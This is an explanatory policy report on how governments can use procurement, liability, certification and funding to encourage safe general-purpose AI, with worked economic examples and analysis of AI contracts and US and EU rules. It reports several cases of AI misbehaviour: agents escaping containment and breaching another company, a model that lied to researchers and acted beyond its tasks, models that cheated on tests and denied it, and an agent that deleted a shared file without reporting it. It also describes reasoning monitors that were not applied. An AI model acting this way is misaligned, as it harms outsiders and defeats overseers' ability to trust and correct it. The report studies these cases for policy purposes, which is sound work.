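# Government incentives for safe and trustworthy general-purpose AI

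## What general-purpose AI is and why firms may supply too little safety

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) as models and systems that perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. These systems draft letters, write computer code, answer questions about a photograph and, in their newer forms, work through long jobs on a computer with little supervision. According to the report, at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week.

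A government that wants general-purpose AI to be safer can order firms to take particular steps. It can also use incentives, which make safety more profitable, such as buying only from careful suppliers or making firms compensate the people they harm. How useful incentives are depends on how much safety firms would supply anyway, and people who know the industry well disagree about that.

### One product and the firms behind it

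A general-purpose AI model is the trained core of a product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes the written instructions that steer the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, the data and tools it can access, and a screen to type into. The same model can be harmless in a tutoring app but dangerous in a hospital's records software.

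Suppose a bank puts a customer assistant on its website. It hires a software company to build the assistant on an AI developer's model, which the software company pays for by use. The developer runs the model in a cloud company's data centres, on chips from another firm. When a customer asks why a payment bounced, the assistant looks up the account, explains why, and may move money.

A developer trains a model and offers it to others. An integrator, such as a software company, builds a product or service on someone else's model. A deployer, such as a bank, uses the system in its own work or offers it to the public. The whole chain, from chips to customer, is called the technology stack. One firm can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also sells ChatGPT directly to the public. Where the firms are separate, the contracts between them largely determine which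 firms an incentive affects.

People often confuse safety with trustworthiness. The bank's assistant is safe if it does not cause harm, and trustworthy if it does what its users have a right to expect and they can tell whether it does. An assistant that gives a customer's account details to a fraudster is unsafe, while one that refuses every request is safe but useless. Nobody should trust an assistant that quotes last year's overdraft fee as confidently as it gives correct answers, though it may do little damage.

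Reliability and safety overlap, since wrong advice about a mortgage can ruin someone financially. The distinction still matters for policy because customers tend to find out eventually that a product is unreliable, and they can then leave. An unsafe product may harm people who were never customers.

### Harm to outsiders

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Neither buyer nor seller takes it into account, so they spend too little on preventing it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. The safeguard prevents an average of $2 million of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But if outsiders bear 70% of the loss from any accident and cannot recover it, the safeguard saves the developer only $0.6 million a year. Even a careful, well-informed developer will then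 do without it if it considers only its own finances.

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions.) OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

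Hugging Face had no part in the exercise. ITPro, a technology news site, reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack and notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's public disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's. A victim who does not know who caused the harm cannot seek compensation from them. By OpenAI's account, the episode did not affect its products or its customers' data, so those customers had no losses to complain about.

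The details so far fit a pure externality, but others complicate that explanation. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It ran them over much of its training and internal use, but not over these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A team inside the company had also seen some of the behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed. A firm that expected to pay for all the damage might have extended its monitors to the tests. But it might equally have made the same mistake, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, which the company already had strong reason to protect. This incident alone therefore cannot show whether the cause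 was a weak incentive or an ordinary lapse.

OpenAI did bear costs afterwards. It paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Most public information about the causes comes from OpenAI itself. One exception is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a separate inquiry published after six days on OpenAI's premises.

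The incident also shows how much a model can differ from a system. OpenAI ran its tests without the protections used in its commercial products. When the company later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold. That should reassure the bank, whose assistant would come with similar protections. It is less reassuring for outsiders, because the harm to Hugging Face came from a laboratory rather than a product.

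### Quality that buyers cannot see

Suppose two developers offer the bank models that look equally capable. One has spent heavily on making its model report accurately what it has and has not done, and charges 10% more. If the bank cannot check the difference, it has no reason to pay the extra 10%. The careful developer then earns no return on that spending and comes under pressure to cut it. The market can shift towards the worse product even though every buyer would gladly pay for the better one.

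The bank should test an AI assistant before buying it, but general-purpose AI is hard to test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, gave five of the most capable models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating on tests of agents is already a challenge for evaluators and may grow as models improve. If an assistant behaves well in a month-long trial, the bank learns something, but less than it would from the same trial of most other software.

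Better information would largely solve this problem, because here the buyer is also the one harmed. It would not solve the problem of harm to outsiders, because even with a perfect report on every model, the bank may still choose one that fraudsters find useful for writing fake letters, as long as the people who receive them bank elsewhere.

### What firms do without an order from government

Firms do some safety work. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 setting out how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Most of this work was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make parts of it a legal requirement.

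A more expensive example came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model due to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had set it.

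A leading company found a fault through its own tests and abandoned a launch over it, while otherwise releasing models "at breakneck speed", in Gangwar's words. Those who think reputation and existing law are enough can fairly cite this case.

But an agent that lies to the people it works for and goes outside its task is a bad product as well as a hazard, and paying customers would have discovered the fault. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a company does when a fault hurts only people who aren't its customers. It also came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had more reason than usual to be careful. The company had other new models on sale, since GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and two more in the GPT-6 family the week before. By mid-November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available for outsiders to test. OpenAI probably gave up some weeks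 of sales, a real loss but much smaller than losing a whole generation of models.

Outsiders also could not see what standard OpenAI used to decide which models to release. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision to hold back another model, Britain's AISI published findings on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tests in which the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters that block such activity, so the result applies more to the model than to the product. OpenAI may have had good reasons for releasing one model and holding back the other, but a bank choosing a supplier has to trust that it did, without being able to check.

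Comparisons between companies could ease the difficulty, and private firms have begun to supply them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios, set in 11 simulated workplaces or similar environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, a small example of both an externality and hidden quality.

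The results for the 20 models lie far apart:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from the same tracker, via a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

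OpenAI achieved a cheating rate under 1% without a law setting a limit, which shows that a developer can keep cheating low and supports sceptics of government action. The tracker also supports their case, because it is a private response to the problem that buyers cannot easily see a model's quality. But a model that cheated in more than six out of ten runs was on the market, and its buyers had no such table to consult until December. InternetUA notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. The two Google models also weaken the idea that a developer's reputation is enough of a guarantee, since a bank that relied on Google's name could have chosen either one.

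The figures do not show why the gap exists. It could reflect spending on safety, different training methods, or the size and age of the models, and an incentive to spend more would obviously change only the first. The rates also come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to reveal cheating, so the bank cannot infer from them how often its own assistant would cheat or how much damage would follow. A cautious buyer would also want to know who pays the tester. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists both companies as users of its security platform. This is weak evidence of bias, because Gray Swan claims the trust of every major AI laboratory, presumably including some that did badly. The real test of the sceptics' case is whether buyers now abandon the models at the bottom of the table, but the tracker is only days old, so it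 is too early to tell.

Evidence from everyday use is thinner. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. The complaints are unverified, and an AI model sorted them by type. About 79% describe negligible or minor damage, while 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. If that is roughly right, customers' complaints and competition can deal with most of what goes wrong. But most of the complaints come from people who were using the agent and saw what it did. People harmed by someone else's agent are much less likely to appear in the collection.

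The evidence suggests that firms do provide some safety voluntarily, but unevenly, and most dependably when paying customers experience the faults themselves. The case for government incentives is strongest when faults harm people other than the customers, or when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones.

### Four levers, and how they differ from a command

Governments have four main ways to encourage AI safety. Through purchasing, a government buys AI only from suppliers that accept its safety conditions, so careless suppliers lose public contracts. Liability law makes a firm pay for harm it causes, so the firm has to count outsiders' losses among its own costs. Under certification, an independent body checks a system or its developer against a standard, and those that pass gain a benefit, such as a mark that buyers recognise or some protection in court. Public funding pays for research,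 testing tools or part of a firm's safety costs, including work that no single firm would pay for because its rivals would benefit too.

Unlike an incentive, a direct command requires a specific action. A law might order every bank to keep a record of each conversation with its AI assistant for five years, and a bank that failed to do so would break the law even if the records were of little use in its case. An incentive changes what the bank gains or loses and leaves the method to the bank, which usually knows better than an official where its assistant is likely to go wrong. However, a firm may weigh the gains and losses and decide to carry on as before. The same measure can also be an incentive for one firm and nearly a command for another. A condition in a government contract is optional for a developer with plenty of private customers, but close to an order for a firm that sells only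 to the government.

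## How incentives pass between developers, cloud hosts and deployers

A government may penalise or reward one firm in the technology stack when another could prevent the harm more cheaply. For example, fining a bank for its AI assistant's mistakes does little good if only the developer can correct them and the bank can't get the developer to act. The bank might offer to pay more for a safer model, write safety requirements into the contract, or use information about rival models to choose a better one. These methods can pass pressure from one firm to the next, but any of them can fail.

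### What each firm can prevent

| Firm or person | What they control | What they cannot easily see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who buys the chips, and the security features built into them | What anyone computes on them |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers, and how well they resist theft of a model | Whether the assistant's answers are right |
| Developer | The model's training, tests and filters, and monitoring across many customers | What each customer connects the model to |
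| Integrator | The assistant's instructions, data sources and permissions | How the developer trained the model |
| Deployer | Which jobs the assistant does, and when staff step in | How the software and the model work inside |
| User | Their own requests, and whether they check the answers | Almost everything else |

Several firms could stop a fraudster who talks the bank's assistant into emptying a customer's account. The software company could limit the size of transfers, the bank could have staff approve large ones, and the developer could train the model to resist that kind of manipulation. The developer's fix may well cost the most, but it would also benefit all its other customers. If the assistant quotes last year's overdraft fee because the bank never updated a file, only the bank can correct the error. No integrator or deployer was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so pressure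 on them could not have prevented it.

Chip makers and cloud hosts are further from most harms, but some pressure still reaches them. For example, a developer that stands to lose a lot if someone steals its model will pay a host for better security. The host matters most when no other upstream firm has control. The developer of a downloadable model often has no practical way to monitor or correct its use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). If the bank runs such a model on rented computers, the host can still cut off the service.

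People disagree about how much to expect of developers. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, and that the law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm. They do not think this justifies exempting developers, because developers are few and powerful and keep control over the systems they release. It is even harder to work out who caused a particular harm. Once an integrator has retrained a model on its own data, nobody can cleanly separate the integrator's work from the developer's, which complicates the rules on component makers and makes lawsuits longer and more expensive.

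*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the economics of accident law the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. When several firms can each reduce the harm, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss gives that firm a reason to spend too little on prevention.

### A fix that is cheapest upstream

Suppose 1,000 firms deploy the same model, and each expects it to cause 2,000 euros of harm a year, which the firm will have to pay for. The developer could halve the harm everywhere with a fix that costs 400,000 euros a year. A deployer could also halve the harm from its own system for 1,500 euros a year.

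No deployer will make its own fix, because it would spend 1,500 euros to save 1,000. Society is also better off without these fixes, since all 1,000 would cost 1.5 million euros and prevent 1 million euros of harm. The developer's fix prevents the same harm for 400,000 euros. Together, the deployers would pay up to 1 million euros a year for the safer model.

If the developer makes the fix and raises its price by 700 euros per deployer, it earns an extra 700,000 euros and keeps 300,000 after costs. Each deployer pays 700 euros more but avoids 1,000 euros of harm, so it is 300 euros better off. Any price rise between 400 and 1,000 euros benefits both sides. A government could therefore get a safer model from a developer it had not regulated by making deployers pay for harm. It could also make the developer pay for the harm, and the developer would then spend 400,000 euros on the fix to save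 1 million. In this ideal case, safety is the same whichever of them the government targets.

The choice starts to matter when deployers cannot tell whether a model is safe, because they will discount a developer's claim to have fixed it. Suppose the developer can offer some test evidence that an unfixed model could not produce, but this leaves deployers only 30% confident that the fix works. Each will pay at most 300 euros for it. That raises 300,000 euros, and the developer has no reason to make the fix.

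Deployers with no bargaining power cannot reward a developer for a safer model if it sells at a list price on standard terms. Suppose a fix would spare a deployer 1,000 euros of harm, but switching to a rival would cost 5,000 euros. No deployer will leave over the missing fix, and none can offer more money for it, so the developer's income stays the same whether or not it makes the fix. By contrast, a powerful developer that can adjust its prices freely could make the fix, charge nearly 1,000 euros more and keep almost the whole gain.

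Too much bargaining power on the deployers' side can also prevent the fix. In the model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the developer spends money on safety first and then negotiates fees with each customer separately. Because the money is already spent, customers can negotiate fees that leave the developer with only part of what the fix is worth. If the developer ends up with 30% of the 1 million euros, it loses 100,000 euros on the fix. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem, because the customers would gladly pay more as a group but separate negotiations do not produce that payment.

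The last difficulty is that some deployers cannot pay damages in full. Suppose the 2,000 euros of expected harm is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a loss of 2 million euros, and every deployer is a small firm with assets of 500,000 euros. Such a firm would go bankrupt after paying a quarter of the damages. Its expected cost is therefore 500 euros a year rather than 2,000, so halving the risk saves it only 250. A thousand of these firms would together pay 250,000 euros for that reduction, which again is too little.

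Milder versions of these problems can together prevent the fix, even when none of them would alone. If deployers bear 80% of the harm, are 70% confident that the fix works, and pay the developer 60% of what it is worth to them, the developer receives 336,000 euros. A government that puts pressure only on deployers is therefore relying on them to bear enough of the harm, have enough confidence in the fix, and pay the developer enough for it.

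### Bargaining between a developer and an integrator

This section has so far assumed that deployers have no safety work worth doing themselves. In practice, developers and deployers usually both contribute, and each may hope that the other will do more. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a developer and a "domain specialist", a firm that adapts the model for one field, much like the bank's software company.

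The two firms first bargain over how to split the revenue from the finished product, with the developer receiving a share δ between 0 and 1. The developer then builds a model with a certain level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further. Each firm tries to maximize its own profit and knows the other's costs. Revenue rises in proportion to performance, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

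To solve the game, the authors work backwards from the specialist's decision. If costs rise with the square of the improvement, final performance is

δ/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)/(2c₁)

where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvement is for the developer and the specialist. The first term is the developer's contribution and the second is the specialist's, so each firm does more when it keeps more of the revenue. For this reason even an all-powerful developer may not want everything. If the specialist's costs are half the developer's, a developer that could dictate the split would keep two-thirds and give the rest away, because the specialist's extra work makes the product worth more. With many specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that some contribute, some sell the model without improving it, and some stay out of the market.

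*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator to that game, which concerns performance and has no government. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The firms then bargain, and the developer and the specialist invest in turn. If either walks away, neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and customers pay more for a safer product.

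With an equal split of revenue and every cost and revenue parameter set to 1, their formulas give the results below, in arbitrary units.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

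Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the safety level of whatever it receives. Safety work by the developer makes the final product safer and raises revenue, and the developer receives half of that increase. Under the second rule, the specialist must reach a safety level of 0.49 even if the developer has done no safety work. Work by the developer would mostly save the specialist money without making the product any safer, so the developer stops. The specialist does all the work for almost no profit, but still prefers that to leaving the market. The final product is slightly less safe than with no rule.

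The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but the same formulas imply that safety could fall by up to a quarter. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, while a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing and one a little above 0.5 makes the product safer. A "weak" rule is therefore one that requires less than the firms would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose a new revenue split once they know the rule, and in their worked case safety still falls to 0.49. They also prove that for every split in which both firms get some revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will lower safety.

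Rules for both firms can leave everyone better off, as in the last row of the table. Each firm would be willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, but without a rule the specialist gains by cutting back once the developer has done its part. A rule that binds both prevents this. The authors suggest this may help explain why some AI firms ask for regulation. The second row shows a less flattering reason for a developer to support rules that apply only to its customers.

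In Tsoy's model, one developer serves several competing customers, and a minimum safety level for those customers never reduces safety investment, unlike in the earlier model, where it can. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier model treats costs, and to its lack of competition and bargaining over fees between the developer and several rival firms. The timing of the deal probably matters too. In the earlier model, the firms agree on how to split revenue before the developer invests, so a developer that cuts its safety work keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the firms set fees after the developer invests, and a developer that leaves more work to its customers can't charge them as much. If timing does matter, the risk of a minimum backfiring is greatest where a long contract fixes the price before the developer decides how much safety work to do.

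In Tsoy's model, a travel agency with a safer chatbot also has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so agencies tend to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. This supports relying on the market, at least for mistakes that cost the agency money. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce rules perfectly. Neither team tests its model on data from real AI firms, so the results are more useful as warnings about what could happen than as forecasts.

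### What AI contracts contain

Contracts could solve several of these problems. A developer could promise a certain level of safety, or agree to cover its customers' losses if the model fails. The available counts suggest that most contracts offer little of this protection. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an undated article by Mack, compares AI vendors with sellers of online software generally, using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

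| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Limits what the vendor must pay | 88% | 81% |
| Limits what the customer must pay | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, so small differences may mean little, but the gap in promises about the product is large enough to take seriously. Caps on liability are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts, so they are not specific to AI vendors.

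A cap on damages can remove almost all of a developer's direct exposure. Suppose the 1,000 deployers that each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2 million euros each pay the developer 1,200 euros a year, under contracts that limit damages to a year's fees. The developer can then expect to pay out a total of 1,200 euros a year, and its 400,000-euro fix would save it 600 euros of that.

A liability cap does not make a model less safe if everything else works. The loss stays with the deployers, who will still pay up to 1 million euros to avoid it if they can afford the damages. The lack of promises about the product may do more harm. An enforceable promise would let a deployer pay for safety it cannot check in advance, because the developer would owe money if the promise proved false.

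An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims, and either the vendor or the customer can give one. A third of the AI vendors in Mack's data indemnify customers against claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property. That promise would not cover a bank's losses if its AI assistant sent money to a fraudster. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI companies have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. Some large customers may well get such terms, but given Mack's figures, they are probably not normal.

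Other indemnities protect the vendor. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analyses 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all require users to indemnify them against certain claims. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer has paid. Clauses like these can partly undo a law that makes developers liable, because a developer that must compensate a victim can try to recover the money from its customer.

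OpenAI's terms for business customers contain a more useful incentive. According to Treude, OpenAI indemnifies these customers against some claims about the model's output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. This gives customers a financial reason to use those features and OpenAI a financial reason to make them work. A similar term for other kinds of harm would expose both firms to losses, as the principle from accident law recommends.

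Consumers get less protection. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues had pairs of readers review the November 2025 terms of six chatbot services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek. All six services make users liable for what the chatbot produces, accept no liability for it themselves, and give no assurance that it is accurate. Users are badly placed to carry this responsibility because they cannot see or change how the model works. Pandit and colleagues argue that some of these terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which examines five providers, also concludes that companies are shifting accountability to users. Neither paper shows what terms a bank could negotiate.

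Developers also use contracts to control their customers' behaviour. The terms of all six services in Pandit and colleagues' study ban certain uses, such as producing harmful content, and allow the company to suspend or close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. A ban is easy to write, but it works only if the developer looks for violations and is willing to lose the customer. Private firms can choose whether to pass such terms along the chain, whereas some US government contracts contain a flow-down clause that requires the main contractor to do so.

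Even thorough tests of a bank's assistant may go out of date when the provider changes the underlying model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines six providers and finds no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes, so a bank may have to detect a change itself before it can decide whether to leave. Four of the six offer fixed versions of their models, and Anthropic commits to giving 60 days' notice before it retires one. But that commitment is in its documentation, which it can change at any time, and not in its commercial terms. OpenAI also acknowledges that the infrastructure changes it makes a few times a year can alter the output of the same model.

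### When a downstream firm becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act sets some of these responsibilities by law. It calls a firm a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that judge whether a person should get a loan, have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, keep technical records and complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the required standard. Deployers have fewer duties.

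Article 25 makes a downstream firm the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

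The bank's assistant is not high-risk while it explains why payments bounce. If the bank starts using it to decide which customers are creditworthy, the bank becomes the provider. The provider's duties then fall on the firm that chose the riskier use, which is the only firm that could have decided against it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by retraining it, generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

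A bank that becomes a provider needs information about the system that only firms further up the chain can supply. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to cooperate and to give the bank the necessary information and technical access. The original provider escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious software company therefore has a reason to include this prohibition in its terms, and a bank that ignores it will have no right to that help. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help it needs.

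Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that plan to build on a model enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do, and to keep that documentation up to date. The documentation must cover at least the model's intended tasks, its usage policy and licence, its size and design, the inputs it accepts, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

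The documents go to the software company that builds the assistant, and the bank sees them only if that company passes them on. The minimum list also leaves out safety test results, so a software company could receive everything on it from two developers and still not know which model is more likely to cheat.

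## How governments write safety terms into AI contracts

A public agency that buys an AI assistant can often write the contract itself, so a seller that wants the business has to accept the agency's terms. The agency could demand test results, warnings of changes and enforceable promises, which private AI contracts mostly lack.

### The steps of a public purchase

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions. It first decides which firms may bid, and it could exclude any firm that has not published a plan for managing its models' risks. Officials can check this condition easily, but a firm that already meets it gains nothing by doing better. The condition also applies to the firm rather than the product, and one developer's models can differ widely, as Google's results in Gray Swan's tests showed.

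The agency then specifies what the assistant must do, such as passing every question about an appeal to staff. Specifications work best against faults that officials can describe in advance, like quoting last year's benefit rate, and are much less useful against faults that nobody has thought of.

An agency can give points for safety when it compares bids, and the more points safety is worth, the more a safer firm can charge and still win. Suppose price is worth 70 points out of 100 and safety tests are worth 30. The cheapest bidder gets all 70 points for price, and a bidder that charges *p* times as much gets 70/*p*. If the cheapest bidder earns 10 points for safety, it scores 80 in total. A rival with 24 points for safety wins if 70/*p* + 24 is more than 80, so it can charge up to 25% more. If safety is worth only 10 points and price 90, the same test results let the rival charge only about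 5% more, so it would lose if its safety work added 10% to its price.

The contract then sets out what the winner must do after the sale, which can include duties about later changes to the model. The agency also needs a right to test the assistant in use, and staff who know how to do so. The contract can let the agency end the purchase or suspend the assistant, and can make the supplier pay to remove it. These terms put less pressure on the supplier if the agency has already let go of the staff who used to answer the phones.

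### The federal rules behind the GSA clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other federal agencies can order. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026 and mostly covers what happens after a supplier wins a contract. The clause grew out of instructions from the White House and its budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

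OMB issued two general memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, requires agencies to test a system and assess its likely impact before relying on it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, and to monitor it afterwards. M-25-22 covers purchasing. It requires contracts to bar suppliers from training publicly available models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. It also sets a policy of buying American AI where possible. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, connects this policy with GSA's first draft of its AI procurement terms.

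In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers large language models (LLMs), the models that generate text in chatbots and most other general-purpose systems. Agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and political neutrality. Contracts must also make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke these terms. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry out the order in memorandum M-26-04 and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

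These documents combine several aims, all of which GSA had to fit into a single clause. Testing before use is a conventional safety measure, while truthfulness concerns reliability. Neutrality is partly a political demand, and the buy-American policy has more to do with industry and national security.

### How the clause changed between drafts

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, a second draft on 17 June and the final text at the end of September. The first draft followed the government's break with the AI developer Anthropic (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares the two drafts, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*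 (2026) quotes the main terms of the final version.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor provides or uses in the work | LLMs that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | LLM products that the government buys, including document tools |
| Bias and accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | A duty to "ensure" that the system follows them | "Reasonable efforts" at accurate and objective answers |
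| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must use US-controlled LLMs as much as possible | Foreign-control terms need not pass down to fully open models |
| Other firms in the chain | Contractor responsible for every AI provider | Separate terms for four roles | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
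| Cost of removal after termination | All reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the order |

The March draft also contained a term that could have made AI systems less safe. It gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's own policies. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its parameters, so the term targeted the filters and instructions around the model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the term would have restricted filters and guardrails that go beyond what the law requires.

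There is a reasonable argument for banning refusals based on company policy. A government analyst may need to examine malicious code that a filter designed for the public would block, and officials may object to a private firm deciding which lawful work they can do. But these outer protections matter a great deal, as OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in showed. An agency could negotiate an exception for its malware analysts without banning every such refusal. GSA removed both the ban on refusals and the broad licence in June, after contractors objected to them.

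The same draft tightened the neutrality rule by requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model followed the principles. Jenner & Block warned that contractors could no longer excuse a failure by citing their AI provider's commercial practices. An integrator would have had to guarantee the political neutrality of a model that it had not trained and could not inspect. Some of its providers might not have known that they were supplying a federal contract.

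GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause over the summer. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections, which include the possible exclusion of open-source AI. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties for developers of open-weight models "unworkable". Anyone can download these models' parameters, so a contractor that uses one may have no negotiated contract with its developer in which to include the government's terms.

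The final clause drops the list of principles and most references to them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). She thought the changes showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. But the executive order still applies, and GSA can still ask suppliers how they test for compliance with the principles. GSA also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what that phrase meant.

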